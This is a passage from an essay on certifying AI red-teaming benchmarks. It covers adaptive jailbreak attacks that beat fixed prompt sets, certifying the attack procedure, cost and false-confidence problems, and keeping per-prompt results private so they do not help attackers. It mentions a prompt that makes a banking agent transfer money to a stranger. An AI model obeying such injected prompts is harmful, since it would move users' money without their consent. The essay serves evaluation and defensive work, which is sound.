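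The lack of a unit is a stronger argument against the word "certified". When NIST's software group started SARD in 2005, it called the collection the Standard Reference Dataset. According to Black, the group soon renamed it twice, the second time to be "less presumptuous". If users took "certified" to mean that someone had measured harm, a catalog would do better with a more modest word such as "replicated".

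Another difference from rice is that attackers adapt to the test. PRISM Eval's prompts became far more effective once it adapted them to the model, so results on 400 fixed prompts can't predict how a system will do against someone who keeps trying. A review date doesn't solve this, because an attacker may need only an afternoon to adapt.

A producer could instead certify the attack procedure, specifying the program that rewrites the prompts, the model that program uses and the number of attempts. Each tester would then generate new attacks on their own system, much as chemists apply one extraction procedure to different soils. As with any fixed test, the certificate would still cover only this one attacker, and a more skilled one could do better.

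Certification may also favor rich institutions. Reuel and colleagues worry that requirements such as involving subject experts could exclude researchers with fewer resources and connections, and make benchmarks less diverse. An AI company could easily afford the $2,800 for the characterized grade, but many students could not. Unknown authors could still get a listing for half a day's work, which the old Inspect Evals rule would usually have denied them. They can also exchange audits, but can't do much about a lack of reputation. The certified grade would still favor established groups unless catalogs or funders paid for replications, probably starting with the most widely used datasets.

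Certificates may also create false confidence. Users may see the grade and skip the rest, and even a good producer makes mistakes, as NIST did with the sodium in its rice flour. Reuel and colleagues warn that their own scores provide only minimum assurance and can't show that a benchmark suits a particular purpose. The best reply is that a bare listing already gives users false confidence, without any numbers to correct it. A catalog could test whether certificates help by showing the PayFraud-400 page to 30 evaluators and asking what a success rate of 2% would prove. If many answered that the model is safe, the maintainers should redesign the page before using it.

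Detailed records could also help attackers. A table of success rates for each prompt would show them which requests to try first, and stored responses to harmful prompts may contain usable instructions. The judge's errors could also reveal a style of attack that it usually misses. The public certificate should therefore contain totals, while the producer and its auditors keep the stored responses and the results for each prompt private.

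However, *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (2026), a Hugging Face guide, notes that private methods, code and data are harder for others to scrutinize. An outside team should therefore check whatever the producer keeps private, and the certificate should name that team. Most of the other fields, such as the license, ancestors and review date, are of little use to an attacker.

Some red-teamers don't need to measure anything. If someone finds one prompt that makes a banking agent transfer money to a stranger, the bank should fix the problem whether or not the prompt came from a well-labeled dataset. Requiring an audit first would only delay the repair. A loose collection of such prompts belongs in a catalog as "listed", with "finding failures" as its intended use. Its curators need the further evidence only when they want to report a percentage for a system or claim that one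 system is safer than another.
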